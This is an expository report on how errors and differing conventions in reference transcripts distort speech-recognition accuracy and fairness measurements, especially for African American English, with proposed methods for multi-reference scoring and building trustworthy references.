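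The most direct evidence of shared error comes from a test of 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of European Parliament speeches, in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026). To find mistakes in the reference transcripts, the researchers looked for places where four accurate models all made the same correction. This flagged about 3% of the reference words, and 93% of the corrections also appeared in a version checked by people. The six best-scoring models on the benchmark reproduced between 18% and 30% of the flagged mistakes. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced more than 10%.

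Many speeches begin with "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcripts systematically leave this out. The six best-scoring models almost always left it out too when they transcribed the full recordings. They could recognize the words, because when the researchers gave them only the opening seconds of the same recordings, they transcribed the phrase between 67% and 100% of the time.

Many models copied the reference less often when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, so much of the copying seems to depend on the sound of the benchmark's recordings. The researchers don't know how the models came to do this. Their results show that systems can reproduce a reference's mistakes often enough to affect scores, but not how often a system and a transcriber make the same mistake because neither can interpret AAE reliably.

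A simpler form of shared error arises when the reference comes from an ASR system. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) used ASR to evaluate software that removes noise from speech. When it replaced the human reference with the ASR system's own transcript of the clean recording, measured accuracy rose by roughly 2 points. The system presumably made some of the same mistakes on the clean and processed recordings, and those no longer counted as errors.

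Shared error is not always large. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems using a reference drafted from places where the systems agreed, which could have favored them. To check, the researchers rebuilt the reference 11 times, each time leaving out one system's contribution, and no system's WER rose by more than 0.3 points. This is good evidence that no single system had shaped the reference in its own favor. The check can't detect a mistake that all 11 systems make, because when one is left out, the other ten still put the mistake in the reference. The panel that Lebryk and colleagues used also can't flag a reference error that a panel member makes. That may be one reason the six best-scoring models reproduced more of the errors found by human annotators, between 38% and 52%.

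These rates give some sense of how realistic the reversed gap is. In that example, the system reproduced 14 of the reference's 17.1 points of error, or 82%. If it reproduced only 30% of them, and the system and reference never made different errors on the same word, its measured error for AAE would be 24.8%, well above the true 18%. If it reproduced 52%, its measured error would be 17.3%, nearly correct by coincidence. Compared with the SAE score of 8.5%, the true gap of 13 points would appear as 16 points at the lower copying rate and 9 at the higher one. The gap would reverse only if the system copied at least 78% of the reference's errors, a higher rate than any Lebryk and colleagues found. Exaggerated and understated gaps therefore seem more likely than reversed ones, although copying rates on AAE could be quite different from those on parliamentary speeches.

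### Why the reference matters more as systems improve

A system that makes few errors can't share many with the reference. As *s* falls, *a* and *b* must also fall, and *d* approaches *r*. In the simplified model, measured error is always within *s* of the reference error. If a system with a true error of 2% is scored against a reference with an error of 17.1%, its measured error will be between 15.1% and 19.1%, nearly all of it due to the transcriber's mistakes.

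A more accurate system can even score worse than a less accurate one. Suppose a reference omits 5% of the words spoken. An older system has a true error of 8%, half of which comes from missing words that the reference also omits. Its measured error is 5%, made up of the 4% that only the system gets wrong and the 1% that only the reference omits. A newer system has a true error of 3% but shares only half a percentage point of the reference's omissions, so its measured error is 7% (2.5% plus 4.5%).

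In *Word error rate is broken*, from the ASR company AssemblyAI, Foster (2026) reports customer complaints that a new model had a higher WER than the one it replaced. When staff listened to the recordings, they found that most of the new model's "errors" were spoken words that the human transcribers had missed, such as a patient quietly saying "okay" while a doctor was talking. WER counts each of these as an insertion. AssemblyAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, and Foster doesn't say how many errors the staff checked, but the WER formula predicts this result for a good system and a reference with many omissions.

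A very low measured error can also be a warning sign. If a system's measured error is below the reference error, the system must have reproduced some of the reference's mistakes, and *a* must be at least *r* − *d*. For example, a system with a measured error of 6% against a reference with an error of 17.1% must share at least 11 points of error with it. Lebryk and colleagues likewise note that any model with a WER below 3% on VoxPopuli's original transcripts must be copying errors in those transcripts.

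### What happened when evaluators corrected speech benchmarks

*AA-WER v2.0* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compared ASR systems before and after correcting the references by hand. The corrections covered 628 clips from VoxPopuli and six long recordings from Earnings22, a collection of company earnings calls. In one VoxPopuli reference, the transcriber had written "third counties" for "third countries", so a system that got the word right would have been marked wrong.

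| | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in WER | −3.5 points | −5.6 points |
| Largest fall | −5.4 points (Rev AI) | −7.7 points (Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR Flash) |
| Systems whose WER rose | One (Google's Chirp 2, +1.4 points) | None |

If the corrected references were perfect, each fall would equal *r* − *a* − *b*, the amount by which the original reference made the system look worse than it was. Rev AI's result would then mean that at least 5.4% of the words in the original VoxPopuli references were wrong. That is more than the 3% that Lebryk and colleagues flagged, but they counted only mistakes on which all four panel models agreed. Transcription conventions may also explain part of the difference, since Artificial Analysis restored repeated words and removed fragments of unfinished ones.

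The changes were uneven enough to affect rankings. Rev AI gained 6.8 points relative to Chirp 2 on VoxPopuli, where the top three systems were within 0.1 points of each other after correction. Chirp 2's WER may have risen because Chirp 2 made many of the same mistakes as the original reference, or because it omits repeated words that the corrected reference includes.

Lebryk and colleagues produced a clearer reversal by changing the models instead of comparing different ones. In four models, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with copying the benchmark's mistakes and suppressed it. This raised WER against the original VoxPopuli transcripts but lowered it by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones. Anyone choosing between the original and modified versions of a model by official score would have picked the less accurate one. The corrected transcripts were based on agreement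 among other models, so they may also contain errors, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be an artifact.

Having a second person check the reference doesn't remove all the mistakes. For *asr_eval* (2026), one annotator transcribed 92 recordings of two to three minutes and another verified the transcripts. When the researchers lined up several systems' outputs with these references, they still found many errors, including misspellings and places where the annotators had overlooked another acceptable way to write the words.

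Reference error rates can also vary greatly within one benchmark. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) used language models to review the reference answers in seven sets of spoken questions. Overall, 5.1% of the answers were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.1% in one set to 13.4% in another. Many of the wrong answers were outdated or belonged to questions with several acceptable answers, so the figures are weak evidence about errors in transcripts. Still, the range shows that a benchmark's average error rate can be far from the rate in the part that matters to an auditor.

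Artificial Analysis reports only one change in WER per system for each dataset, so its corrected speech benchmarks don't show whether the change differs between speakers with different accents. There is some reason to expect a difference, because its reviewers took care to keep the grammar that speakers actually used, particularly speakers with accents. An auditor who corrects a reference should therefore report the change in WER separately for each group.

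Artificial Analysis dropped a third dataset, AMI, which contains recordings of meetings, because its transcripts had so many errors that fixing them would have required too many judgment calls. That is reasonable for a general ranking of ASR systems. In a fairness audit, however, the recordings with the worst references may come mostly from the speakers the audit is meant to protect, and dropping them would leave those speakers out of the results.

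## Why transcripts of the same speech disagree, and how to score against several

An auditor who distrusts a reference transcript can order a second one of the same recordings. The two will differ, sometimes by more than the gap between groups that the auditor wants to measure. How the auditor should handle the differences depends on their cause. If one transcriber kept every "um" and the other left them out, both transcripts may suit their purpose, and the auditor can fairly score a system against both. But if one transcriber misheard the speaker, accepting both transcripts means a system that makes the same mistake isn't penalized.

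### Six transcripts of the same interviews

Heuser and colleagues compared six transcripts of about 10 hours of interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). People made four of them. Researchers who knew AAE made the first, which is the corpus's own transcript. Two more came from Rev, a transcription company that employed five of the paper's seven authors. Heuser and colleagues added the accent tag "Other African American" to one of the Rev orders, hoping to get transcribers more familiar with the dialect. Another company, Amberscript, supplied the fourth. The other two transcripts came from Rev's own ASR system and OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, both from 2024 or earlier.

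The researchers ordered verbatim transcripts from both companies, yet the human transcripts differed from one another by about 10% to 20% WER. The two Rev transcripts were the most alike, and the CORAAL and Amberscript transcripts were the furthest apart. For comparison, Koenecke and colleagues found a 16-point racial gap in commercial ASR. The ASR systems' scores changed by about 5 points depending on which human transcript served as the reference.

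Rev's ASR output most resembled the work of Rev's transcribers. Those transcribers all follow one style guide, and the system was trained on transcripts by the same pool of people, so scoring it against Rev's references will tend to overstate its accuracy.

To find out what the differences consisted of, the researchers wrote software tests for three categories:

- verbatim style, such as whether a transcriber kept fillers, repetitions and abandoned words
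- AAE grammar, where one transcript has an AAE form and the other a standard one
- reductions and contractions, such as "gonna" for "going to" or "she'll" for "she will"

Verbatim style accounted for the largest share of differences, AAE grammar for the second largest, and reductions for very few. But *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that all three together accounted for just under 30% of the differences between pairs of transcripts.

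Some of the other 70% of differences are probably also matters of style or grammar, because the grammar category contained only 17 tests and software can't detect some AAE features in text. Stressed "stay", for example, looks the same on the page as unstressed "stay". Others will be mishearings and typing mistakes. The study doesn't show how many of each there were, so it can't support a claim that professional transcripts differ mainly in style.

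Grammar tended to make up a larger share of the differences in pairs involving Rev's transcripts than in other pairs, which led Heuser and colleagues to suspect that Rev's transcribers and ASR system standardize AAE. But Rev's transcripts also had fewer differences in verbatim style, which by itself would raise grammar's share. Rev's style guide is better evidence. It tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", and they can't always do both, for example when a speaker says "she be at the store". The researchers suggest that Rev clarify the instruction or let customers choose whether transcribers keep a dialect's grammar.

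### Disagreement under a single set of rules

Clearer instructions would help, but they wouldn't make transcribers agree. Heuser and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which eight professional transcribers worked independently on the same four-minute recording of five adults talking over dinner in a noisy restaurant in the north-east of England. All eight had linguistic training, followed the same written conventions, and had been trained in features of casual speech that are hard to transcribe.

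The eight transcripts ranged from 656 to 883 words. Only five of the conversation's 170 turns were identical in all eight, the longest being "yeah it is". In 78 turns, no two versions matched. Exact matching is a strict test, since one missing "ooh" spoils a match, and any two transcripts shared about 80% of their words on average. But many of the differences changed the meaning. One transcriber heard the question "can you see in this light?" where another heard "I can't see in this light". One wrote "that's what I said" and others wrote "that's what I was thinking".

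In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment as evidence that trained forensic transcribers can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each takes a different but legitimate view of unclear speech. But the transcribers worked mainly on material for language teaching and similar uses, and weren't forensic specialists. They also all followed the same conventions, so differing conventions can't explain most of their disagreements. In one turn, three transcribers gave the subject of "reckons" as "he", "it" and "I", and at most one of them can be right.

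Taking a majority vote wouldn't always settle such cases. One of eight professional transcribers recorded a speaker saying "it's hard to find exactly what this stuff is", but the other seven transcripts didn't include the sentence. We can't tell from this whether seven people missed it or one imagined it. None of the eight shared the speakers' regional accent, so a majority could easily have been wrong.

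### Verbatim, non-verbatim and legal transcripts

Evaluators can solve the part of the problem caused by differing conventions, but the names of conventions are unreliable. In Rev's *What is Verbatim Transcription?*, the non-verbatim version of one example is "I think we should go to the movies tonight because of the discount." The verbatim version also includes "And so, um, I guess" at the start, a repeated "the", a stutter on "movies" and a laugh at the end. The cleaned sentence is easier to read but omits "I guess". That hardly matters for a trip to the movies, but removing "I guess" from a witness's "I guess the car was blue" makes the witness sound more certain.

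Choi and colleagues treat legal transcription as a third convention that avoids this loss. Transcribers keep hedges and wording that could matter as evidence, but may tidy surface slips, for example by changing "I was go– going" to "I was going".

US federal courts have a more specific rule. As it stood in 2020, the Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* required reporters to transcribe "grammatical errors", contractions and badly constructed sentences as spoken. Reporters normally leave out false starts, stutters and fillers, unless the omission could change the meaning. AAE grammar isn't an error, but the rule also protects it from correction. The profession's own ethics guidance, NCRA's *Altering the official record*, is similarly strict and advises that even a judge who wants a grammatical change to the record must first get all the lawyers to agree.

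Transcripts of recorded evidence, such as wiretaps, can follow yet another standard. *General Guidelines and Requirements for Transcription Translation in a Legal Setting*, a position paper on foreign-language recordings in criminal cases, calls for transcribers to include every repetition, false start and mistake in syntax.

| Convention | Fillers and false starts | Grammar | Hedges such as "I guess" |
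|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim (Rev) | Kept | As spoken | Kept |
| Non-verbatim (Rev; Choi and colleagues) | Removed | Standardized | May be removed |
| Legal (Choi and colleagues) | Some tidied | Exact where it could matter as evidence | Kept |
| Federal court transcript | Usually removed | As spoken | Kept |
| Recorded evidence | Kept | As spoken | Kept |

An evaluator who orders a "legal" reference could therefore receive any of the last three. The rules make the choice fairly easy for a system meant to transcribe federal court sessions. Omitting "um" is usually a convention, but changing "she be" to "she is" is always an error.

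### How far the convention moves a score

In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) measured the effect of transcription convention alone. They paired verbatim and non-verbatim references for two benchmarks, with the same content words in both versions. The pairs still differed by 3.7% WER for recorded talks (TED-LIUM) and 12.1% for recorded meetings (AMI). People say "um" and repeat themselves much more in a meeting than in a rehearsed talk.

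The researchers then separated content loss from style in Whisper's errors. They defined content loss as the share of words in the non-verbatim reference that are missing from the system's output, and attributed the rest of the WER to style. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% against one reference and 7.3% against the other, but its content loss was 3.8% either way. By this measure, style accounted for about 60% of its WER on the meetings.

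That 60% may be too high. A system that adds a word nobody spoke, such as "not", raises its WER without losing any content, so this method would count the mistake as style. Systems sometimes invent text, so an evaluator who uses content loss should check insertions separately.

The choice of convention can also change which system ranks first. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 ASR models on 3,430 clips of people who stutter and scored each model against a verbatim and a non-verbatim reference. The most accurate model on the verbatim references, with a WER of 17.2%, came fifth on the non-verbatim ones. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 came first on the non-verbatim references and second on the verbatim ones. The two models suit different users, because someone dictating an article wants the repetitions removed, while a speech therapist needs to see them.

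Toyin and colleagues trace much of the difference to how the models work. Canary predicts each word partly based on the words it has already produced, which helps it smooth over broken phrases. The model that did best on verbatim references relies more directly on the sound at each moment. Models like Canary may also be more likely to change AAE into standard grammar, but Toyin and colleagues tested only stuttered speech.

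### Merging two references into one

McNamara and colleagues proposed a way to score a system without choosing between transcription conventions. For 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls, they obtained both verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts from Rev, where they all worked. A program aligns the two transcripts word by word and merges them into one reference that branches wherever they differ, keeping both versions. It then finds the path through the merged reference that gives the system the fewest errors.

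Suppose a woman says "Um, she be at the store on Sunday". A verbatim transcriber writes exactly that, a non-verbatim transcriber writes "She is at the store on Sunday", and an ASR system produces "Um, she is at the door on Sunday".

| Reference | Errors | Words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "be" → "is", "store" → "door" | 8 | 25% |
| Non-verbatim | extra "um", "store" → "door" | 7 | 29% |
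| Merged | "store" → "door" | 8 | 12.5% |
| Agreed words only | "store" → "door" | 6 | 17% |

The merged score is lower than both of the others because the system can match "um" from one transcriber and "is" from the other, so it is compared with a sentence that neither person wrote. To limit such mixtures, McNamara and colleagues made each fork cover a whole run of consecutive differences, so that a system must match one transcriber throughout the run. Forking at every word gave lower scores but accepted sentences nobody would say.

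The last row shows their other measure, GOLD WER. It covers only the words on which both transcribers agree, on the theory that these don't depend on convention.

| System | Verbatim | Non-verbatim | Merged | Agreed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Podcasts* | | | | |
| OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% | 4.43% |
| Rev, verbatim mode | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% | 4.35% |
| Rev, non-verbatim mode | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% | 4.29% |
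| *Earnings calls* | | | | |
| OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% | 3.83% |
| Rev, verbatim mode | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% | 5.86% |
| Rev, non-verbatim mode | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% | 4.62% |

The researchers ran OpenAI's system in March 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current products, but they illustrate the method clearly. On the podcasts, Rev's verbatim mode was 3 points ahead of OpenAI when scored against the verbatim reference alone, but the two were almost level on the words that both transcribers agreed on. On the earnings calls, one of Rev's modes had the best score against each single reference, but OpenAI had the best merged score and the best score on agreed words. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev's system matched the references' style better and OpenAI's captured the content better.

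Cleaning up the text with rules was much less effective. The researchers removed fillers, stutters, repeated words, and phrases such as "you know" from the verbatim podcast reference and from OpenAI's output, and standardized numbers and contractions. This lowered the WER from 11.21% to only 9.23%. The rules missed differences such as longer repetitions and places where people talked over one another.

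The fall to 5.45% doesn't prove that half of the original errors were harmless. With a merged reference, the system's output counts as correct wherever it matches either transcript, so merging can only lower the error rate or leave it unchanged. The rate will fall even if the second transcript is full of mistakes, as long as the system makes some of the same ones. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the method can hide human error. They suggest that evaluators with three or more references use voting or weighting to correct mistakes instead of accepting them all.

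Their scoring program also uses an inexact search to save time. On the earnings calls, it gave NVIDIA's Canary-1B a merged WER of 15.69%, although the model scored 8.26% against the non-verbatim reference alone. The model's transcript of one recording contained a long stretch of invented text, and the program failed to find the best alignment around it. With an exact search, the merged score shouldn't exceed any of the single-reference scores, so one that does is a sign that something has gone wrong.

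Scoring only the agreed words avoids accepting one transcriber's mistakes, but it ignores errors in the disputed words. The transcribers agreed on about 93% of the words in the podcast reference. The published word counts imply that OpenAI's system got about 19% of the disputed words wrong, even though matching either transcriber counted as correct, so the measure leaves out the speech on which the system did worst. In the CORAAL interviews, where human transcripts differed by 10% to 20%, it would probably leave out more, including every place where one transcriber kept an AAE form and the other standardized it. In the example above, the system changed "be" to "is", and neither the merged score nor the agreed-word score counts the change as an error.

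*asr_eval* handles this problem better by letting annotators mark acceptable alternatives within a single reference. A system may include or omit a word in curly brackets, such as "{um}", and "{10|ten}" accepts either form. The annotator decides case by case which differences are matters of convention. For AAE, an annotator could make fillers optional but accept only "be" where the speaker said "be".

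Annotators can also insert a wildcard, which matches any words, where they can't make out the speech. This is more honest than guessing, but it removes that speech from the test. If annotators who don't know AAE use wildcards freely, they will mostly remove the sentences they found difficult, and the system's score will improve for the speakers it may serve worst. An auditor should report how much speech the wildcards cover for each group.

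### Reporting a range

Choi and colleagues object to any method that ends in a single number. They argue that evaluators who enforce one convention as the truth commit what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. In their view, an evaluator harms speakers with aphasia by scoring transcripts of their speech against a cleaned-up reference, because the convention leaves no way to count their hesitations and repairs as meaningful. Clinicians use those features in diagnosis.

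They propose the *WER-Range*, the lowest and highest WER that a system gets across a set of legitimate conventions. They also recommend naming the convention behind each score, which takes no extra effort.

A second measure, *Epistemic Injustice Distance* (EID), estimates what a group loses when the evaluator enforces one convention. For each utterance, take the WER under the enforced convention and subtract the lowest WER under any accepted convention. EID is the average of these differences over all of the group's utterances:

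EID = average of (WER under the enforced convention − lowest WER under any accepted convention)

If a system's WER for an utterance is 30% against a non-verbatim reference, 20% against a legal one and 10% against a verbatim one, enforcing the non-verbatim convention adds 20 percentage points to the WER compared with the verbatim one. Choi and colleagues regard a higher EID for one group than for another as evidence of injustice.

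They tested the idea on about nine hours of recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews. The sample had 30 speakers with aphasia, 12 of them with the non-fluent kind, and 29 controls without it. Rev's transcribers produced verbatim, legal and non-verbatim references. The table shows how one output, from version 2 of Rev's ASR in verbatim mode, scored against each reference.

| Speakers | Verbatim | Legal | Non-verbatim |
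|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.81% | 10.46% | 17.38% |
| Control | 4.03% | 5.71% | 8.76% |
| Fluent aphasia | 14.95% | 13.92% | 26.06% |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 17.53% | 19.60% | 30.44% |
| Gap, non-fluent minus control | 13.50 points | 13.89 points | 21.68 points |

The WER-Range for this output is 9.81% to 17.38%. WER is higher against the non-verbatim reference because that reference omits the fillers and repetitions that the system kept, so they count as insertions. People with non-fluent aphasia produce more fillers and repetitions, so the WER gap between them and the control speakers grows from 13.50 to 21.68 points, although the system's output hasn't changed.

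When Rev's system ran in non-verbatim mode, the pattern reversed, with a gap of 19.84 points against the verbatim reference and 10.72 against the non-verbatim one. Each mode therefore looks fairer than the other when scored against the reference in its own style, so an auditor who used only one reference could recommend either mode, depending on which reference it was.

Convention doesn't explain the whole gap. Even under the most favorable reference, the verbatim output had a WER more than four times as high for speakers with non-fluent aphasia as for control speakers. The extra penalty also isn't always an artifact, because fillers make captions harder to read, and the non-verbatim score is the relevant one for someone who wants readable captions. The range of scores shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference, but the evaluator still has to choose one.

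Choi and colleagues also didn't calculate EID the way they defined it. Their definition uses the best convention for each utterance, but their reported figures use the best convention for each group as a whole. For non-fluent speakers, they subtracted 17.53% from 30.44% to get 12.91 points, and the same method gave 4.73 points for control speakers. The two procedures can give different results. Suppose a group has two equally long utterances, both with a WER of 30% under the enforced convention. The first has a WER of 10% against a verbatim reference and 20% against a legal one, and the second has the reverse. The definition gives an EID of 20 points, because the lowest WER for each utterance is 10%. The group calculation gives only 15, because both alternatives average 15% across the group.

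The published figures are therefore probably too low for every group, and the published difference between groups, 8.18 points, could be too low or too high. The paper reports an EID of exactly zero for systems whose mode matches the enforced convention, but by definition the EID would be zero only if that convention gave the lowest score for every utterance. The WER-Range doesn't have this problem because it uses only the overall scores.

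The exact sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because the study had only 12 non-fluent speakers and didn't estimate statistical uncertainty. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they haven't tested their measures on dialects. They also overstate a finding they use to support the wider argument, crediting Heuser and colleagues with showing that transcribers' style choices, and not ASR's handling of sound, drive substantial disparities for AAE speakers. Heuser and colleagues examined only AAE interviews, so they couldn't measure a disparity with anyone else, and their three categories left more than 70% of the differences unexplained.

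### Which conventions should count

The result of any method that accepts several references depends on which references the evaluator allows. Choi and colleagues set three conditions for a legitimate transcription convention. It must be recognized by professional guidelines or standards, serve an identifiable purpose, and not be designed to make a particular system look good or bad. These conditions rule out deleting every third word or writing a reference to match a system's known mistakes.

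They don't rule out rewriting AAE. Choi and colleagues' definition of non-verbatim transcription includes standardizing grammar. Companies sell this kind of transcription, it makes text easier to read for people unused to the dialect, and it isn't tied to any particular ASR system. A system that changes "the coffee be cold" to "the coffee is cold" would therefore match a legitimate reference, even though it changed the meaning. EID would then treat the lower score from the rewritten reference as the fair one, and count the difference between the two scores as a penalty the speaker suffers under the accurate reference.

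Choi and colleagues write that professional recognition of a transcription convention isn't enough, because institutions may have developed it without the people whose speech it represents. A fully just evaluation would add conventions that those communities made or helped to make. Linguists already have ways of writing AAE that treat habitual "be" as grammar instead of error, and an evaluator could include a reference transcript written that way.

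But a bad reference can still distort the score after a good one is added, because EID and the merged score both use whichever version favors the system. A system that rewrites AAE can still get credit from the non-verbatim transcript. To prevent this, the evaluator has to exclude references that change the dialect's grammar or report the score against each reference separately. Choi and colleagues recommend separate scores as a more informative alternative to the range, and for dialects they are clearly better. If a system scores 8% against a reference with standardized grammar and 15% against one that keeps AAE grammar, readers can see that much of its apparent accuracy may depend on rewriting.

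The purpose of the transcript should determine which score counts. For federal court records, the Judicial Conference's rule on grammar excludes the standardized reference. A company that captions entertainment might accept that reference, preferably after asking the speakers.

McNamara and colleagues estimate that a second transcript roughly doubles the cost. Choi and colleagues suggest starting with 10% to 20% of the recordings and ordering more only if the scores vary widely between conventions. They also propose making one careful verbatim transcript and deriving the others from it by simple rules. The limited success of rule-based cleaning on the podcasts suggests that this will work for fillers but miss much else. The original transcript must be verbatim because rules can delete "um" but cannot detect that a transcriber wrote "is" when the speaker said "be".

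### Mistakes that every reference contains

Choi and colleagues also limit their argument to disagreements between transcription policies. It doesn't cover disagreements that arise because one transcriber knows a dialect and another doesn't, which are the kind the Philadelphia experiment would lead an auditor to expect for AAE.

A second reference prevents some of the scoring errors caused by transcribers mishearing words. With a merged reference, a system that gets a word right loses credit only when both transcribers got it wrong. If two transcribers each got 17.1% of words wrong, as the Philadelphia reporters did on average, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3% of words.

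The two transcribers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because people with similar training find the same sentences difficult. Suppose both transcribers made all their errors in the same 40% of sentences, but independently within those sentences. Both would then be wrong on about 7% of words. If they misheard exactly the same words, both would be wrong on 17.1%, and the second reference would remove none of the false errors. Each added reference also makes it more likely that a system's real mistake goes uncounted, because the mistake only has to match one of the transcripts.

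References ordered from the same company are more likely to share mistakes. McNamara and colleagues and Choi and colleagues each used a single company, which helped them isolate the effect of transcription conventions, but an auditor worried about mishearing needs transcribers with different knowledge. Ordering a different style from the same company won't necessarily provide that. Of the four human transcripts of the CORAAL interviews, the two from Rev were the most similar to each other, even though an African American accent specialist had been requested for one of them.

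One Philadelphia reporter heard the "been" in "That cop partner been got transferred" as the name "Ben". If two transcribers both make this mistake, the merged reference will include "Ben" among the agreed words. A system that correctly writes "been" will then get an error under the verbatim, non-verbatim and legal conventions, and the narrow range between its scores will make the result look reliable. A third transcript will help only if its transcriber recognizes stressed "been".

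## Making a reference transcript that can be trusted

To catch a shared mistake like "Ben", an evaluator can have two people who know the dialect transcribe each recording separately, then listen again to settle their differences and produce an adjudicated reference. The steps below come from corpus linguistics, forensic phonetics and speech technology, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

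### Choosing the recordings

The recordings should vary in dialect, setting and audio quality, and each dialect should appear in every setting. If all the AAE speech came from noisy phone calls and all the SAE speech from quiet offices, nobody could tell whether dialect or noise caused a difference in error rates.

Error rates also vary widely among speakers of the same dialect. Markl and Lai, in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, ran Google's ASR on 13 self-recorded diaries from people in and around Edinburgh. WER for the six speakers of Scottish English ranged from 20.9% to 88.9%. A few minutes of speech from each of many speakers is therefore a better guide to a group than hours from a few.

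Linguists often plan such a sample as a grid. For the Washington, DC, part of CORAAL, Kendall and Farrington (2022), in *The Open Handbook of Linguistic Data Management*, describe a grid of four age groups, three social classes and two genders, with a target of two speakers in each of the 24 cells. They couldn't fill every cell. The recordings from around 2016, for example, include no men in their twenties from the highest class group. An evaluator could instead divide speakers by how many AAE features they use, where they are speaking and how noisy the recording is. If a cell stays empty or nearly empty, the evaluator shouldn't draw conclusions about those speakers.

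### Writing the rules first

Transcribers need specific written rules for dialect grammar before they start. Without rules, each person will follow their own habits, and vague rules can be just as bad.

Rev tells transcribers in its guide to follow English grammar yet keep "the integrity of what was spoken". According to Heuser and colleagues, Rev also says there that it can't cover specific points of grammar and expects transcribers to know American English grammar or research it. A transcriber who hears "she be at the store" and looks up the verb will probably read that it should be "is". So the instruction may lead the most conscientious transcribers to rewrite the dialect.

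Rev's *Style Guide References*, a help page for customers, has the same ambiguity. It says that transcribers type speakers' own words, but also that transcripts use "American English grammar". Transcribers may also correct a clear mispronunciation that would hinder understanding, such as "warshar" for "washer". A transcriber who doesn't know "finna", which means "about to", could easily mistake it for a mispronunciation. Customers can't solve this by adding a note to their order, because Rev accepts special instructions only for its premium captions.

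Some organizations have clearer rules. SpeakWrite, another transcription company, tells its typists to type as dictated and not to correct a client's grammar, although in ordinary jobs they change "gonna" to "going to". The user guide for CORAAL (2018) treats grammar and accent differently. Transcribers keep "was" where standard English has "were", but they write "working" even if the speaker says "workin'". A table lists which reduced forms to keep, including "tryna" and "finna", and which to spell out, including "talmbout", which is always written as "talking about". The Margaret Walker Center's *OH Transcription Style Guide* (2024), for oral history interviews, has a separate section on African American Vernacular English.

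An evaluator could start from CORAAL's rules, but its guide describes the transcripts mainly as a way to search and browse the recordings, not as an exact textual record. A reference for scoring court transcripts would need additions, such as a way to mark stressed "been".

It's worth having two people transcribe about ten minutes of speech as a trial. If they clearly heard the same construction but wrote it differently, the rule for transcribing it needs rewriting before the main work begins.

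### Testing the transcribers

Candidate transcribers should take a test in the dialect, scored separately for each dialect feature, because neither race nor experience predicted accuracy in the Philadelphia experiment. Scripted AAE sentences like the ones used in that experiment work well. If no candidate is accurate on every feature, pairing people with different weaknesses makes it less likely that both will make the same mistake.

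Every transcriber might fail, since none of the Philadelphia reporters reached 95%. Jones and Kalbfeld write that Jones has worked with a company called CulturePoint to develop training in nonstandard dialects for transcribers, but they give no results for it. An evaluator who trains transcribers should therefore retest them afterwards on new sentences.

Transcribers should also have the whole recording, because someone who has heard the full interview is more likely to know, for example, whether the speaker has a friend called Ben. According to Heuser and colleagues, the commercial transcribers of the CORAAL interviews each received only a section of the audio, while the corpus's own team could listen to all of it.

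### Keeping suggestions away from the transcribers

The two transcribers should work from the audio alone, without seeing each other's work, the official transcript or an ASR draft. The strongest reason for this comes from forensic experiments on *priming*, the effect of a suggestion on what people then perceive.

Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, played 76 people a minute of very unclear audio from a covert recording used in a murder trial. In their first transcripts, one of them wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up to fit the sounds loosely. Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners to find that phrase in the recording, and all 37 said they heard it or thought they did. Thirty of them transcribed the audio again, and 24 (80%) wrote the phrase. In the other group, which received a different suggestion, only 13% wrote it on their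 second attempt, so listening again explains little of the increase.

The other suggestion was "at the start we made a pact", an inaccurate phrase from the police transcript that had helped convict the defendant. Nobody wrote it before Fraser suggested it, but 23% of those who transcribed again afterwards did. Suggestions also changed how people heard other parts of the recording. Among those told to listen for the bank account, the share who wrote "bank" in a different section rose from 3% to 37%.

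These recordings were much less clear than those of most interviews or testimony, and a suggestion probably has less effect when the speech is clear. But people who don't know AAE well may find even clear recordings of it hard to understand, so a suggestion may influence them too.

*A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from an ASR draft can halve transcription time with similar quality, but warns that it can introduce bias if the transcriber isn't conscientious. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that corrected drafts can be more accurate than fully manual transcripts. For the 2024 study, two people independently corrected each draft from OpenAI's Whisper, watching for its known tendencies, such as leaving out repeated words.

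However, people correcting a draft transcript can leave many of its errors uncorrected. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups correcting ASR output lowered its WER from 9.3% to 6.2%, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. They were working on live captions, and people with time to replay the audio would presumably do better.

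Even when people have that time, the finished reference can favor the system that wrote the draft. For *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026), annotators made references for 27 German survey interviews by correcting drafts from an ASR system called CrisperWhisper. They changed about 9% of the draft's words. When the researchers scored several systems against the reference, they found 418 words in it (0.73%) that only CrisperWhisper's draft matched, while most of the other systems agreed on something else. The draft's WER was 7.4%, and the next-best system's was 8.0%. If the other systems were right about most of those words, the draft's lead came from errors left in the reference. The researchers declined to rank the draft against the runner-up.

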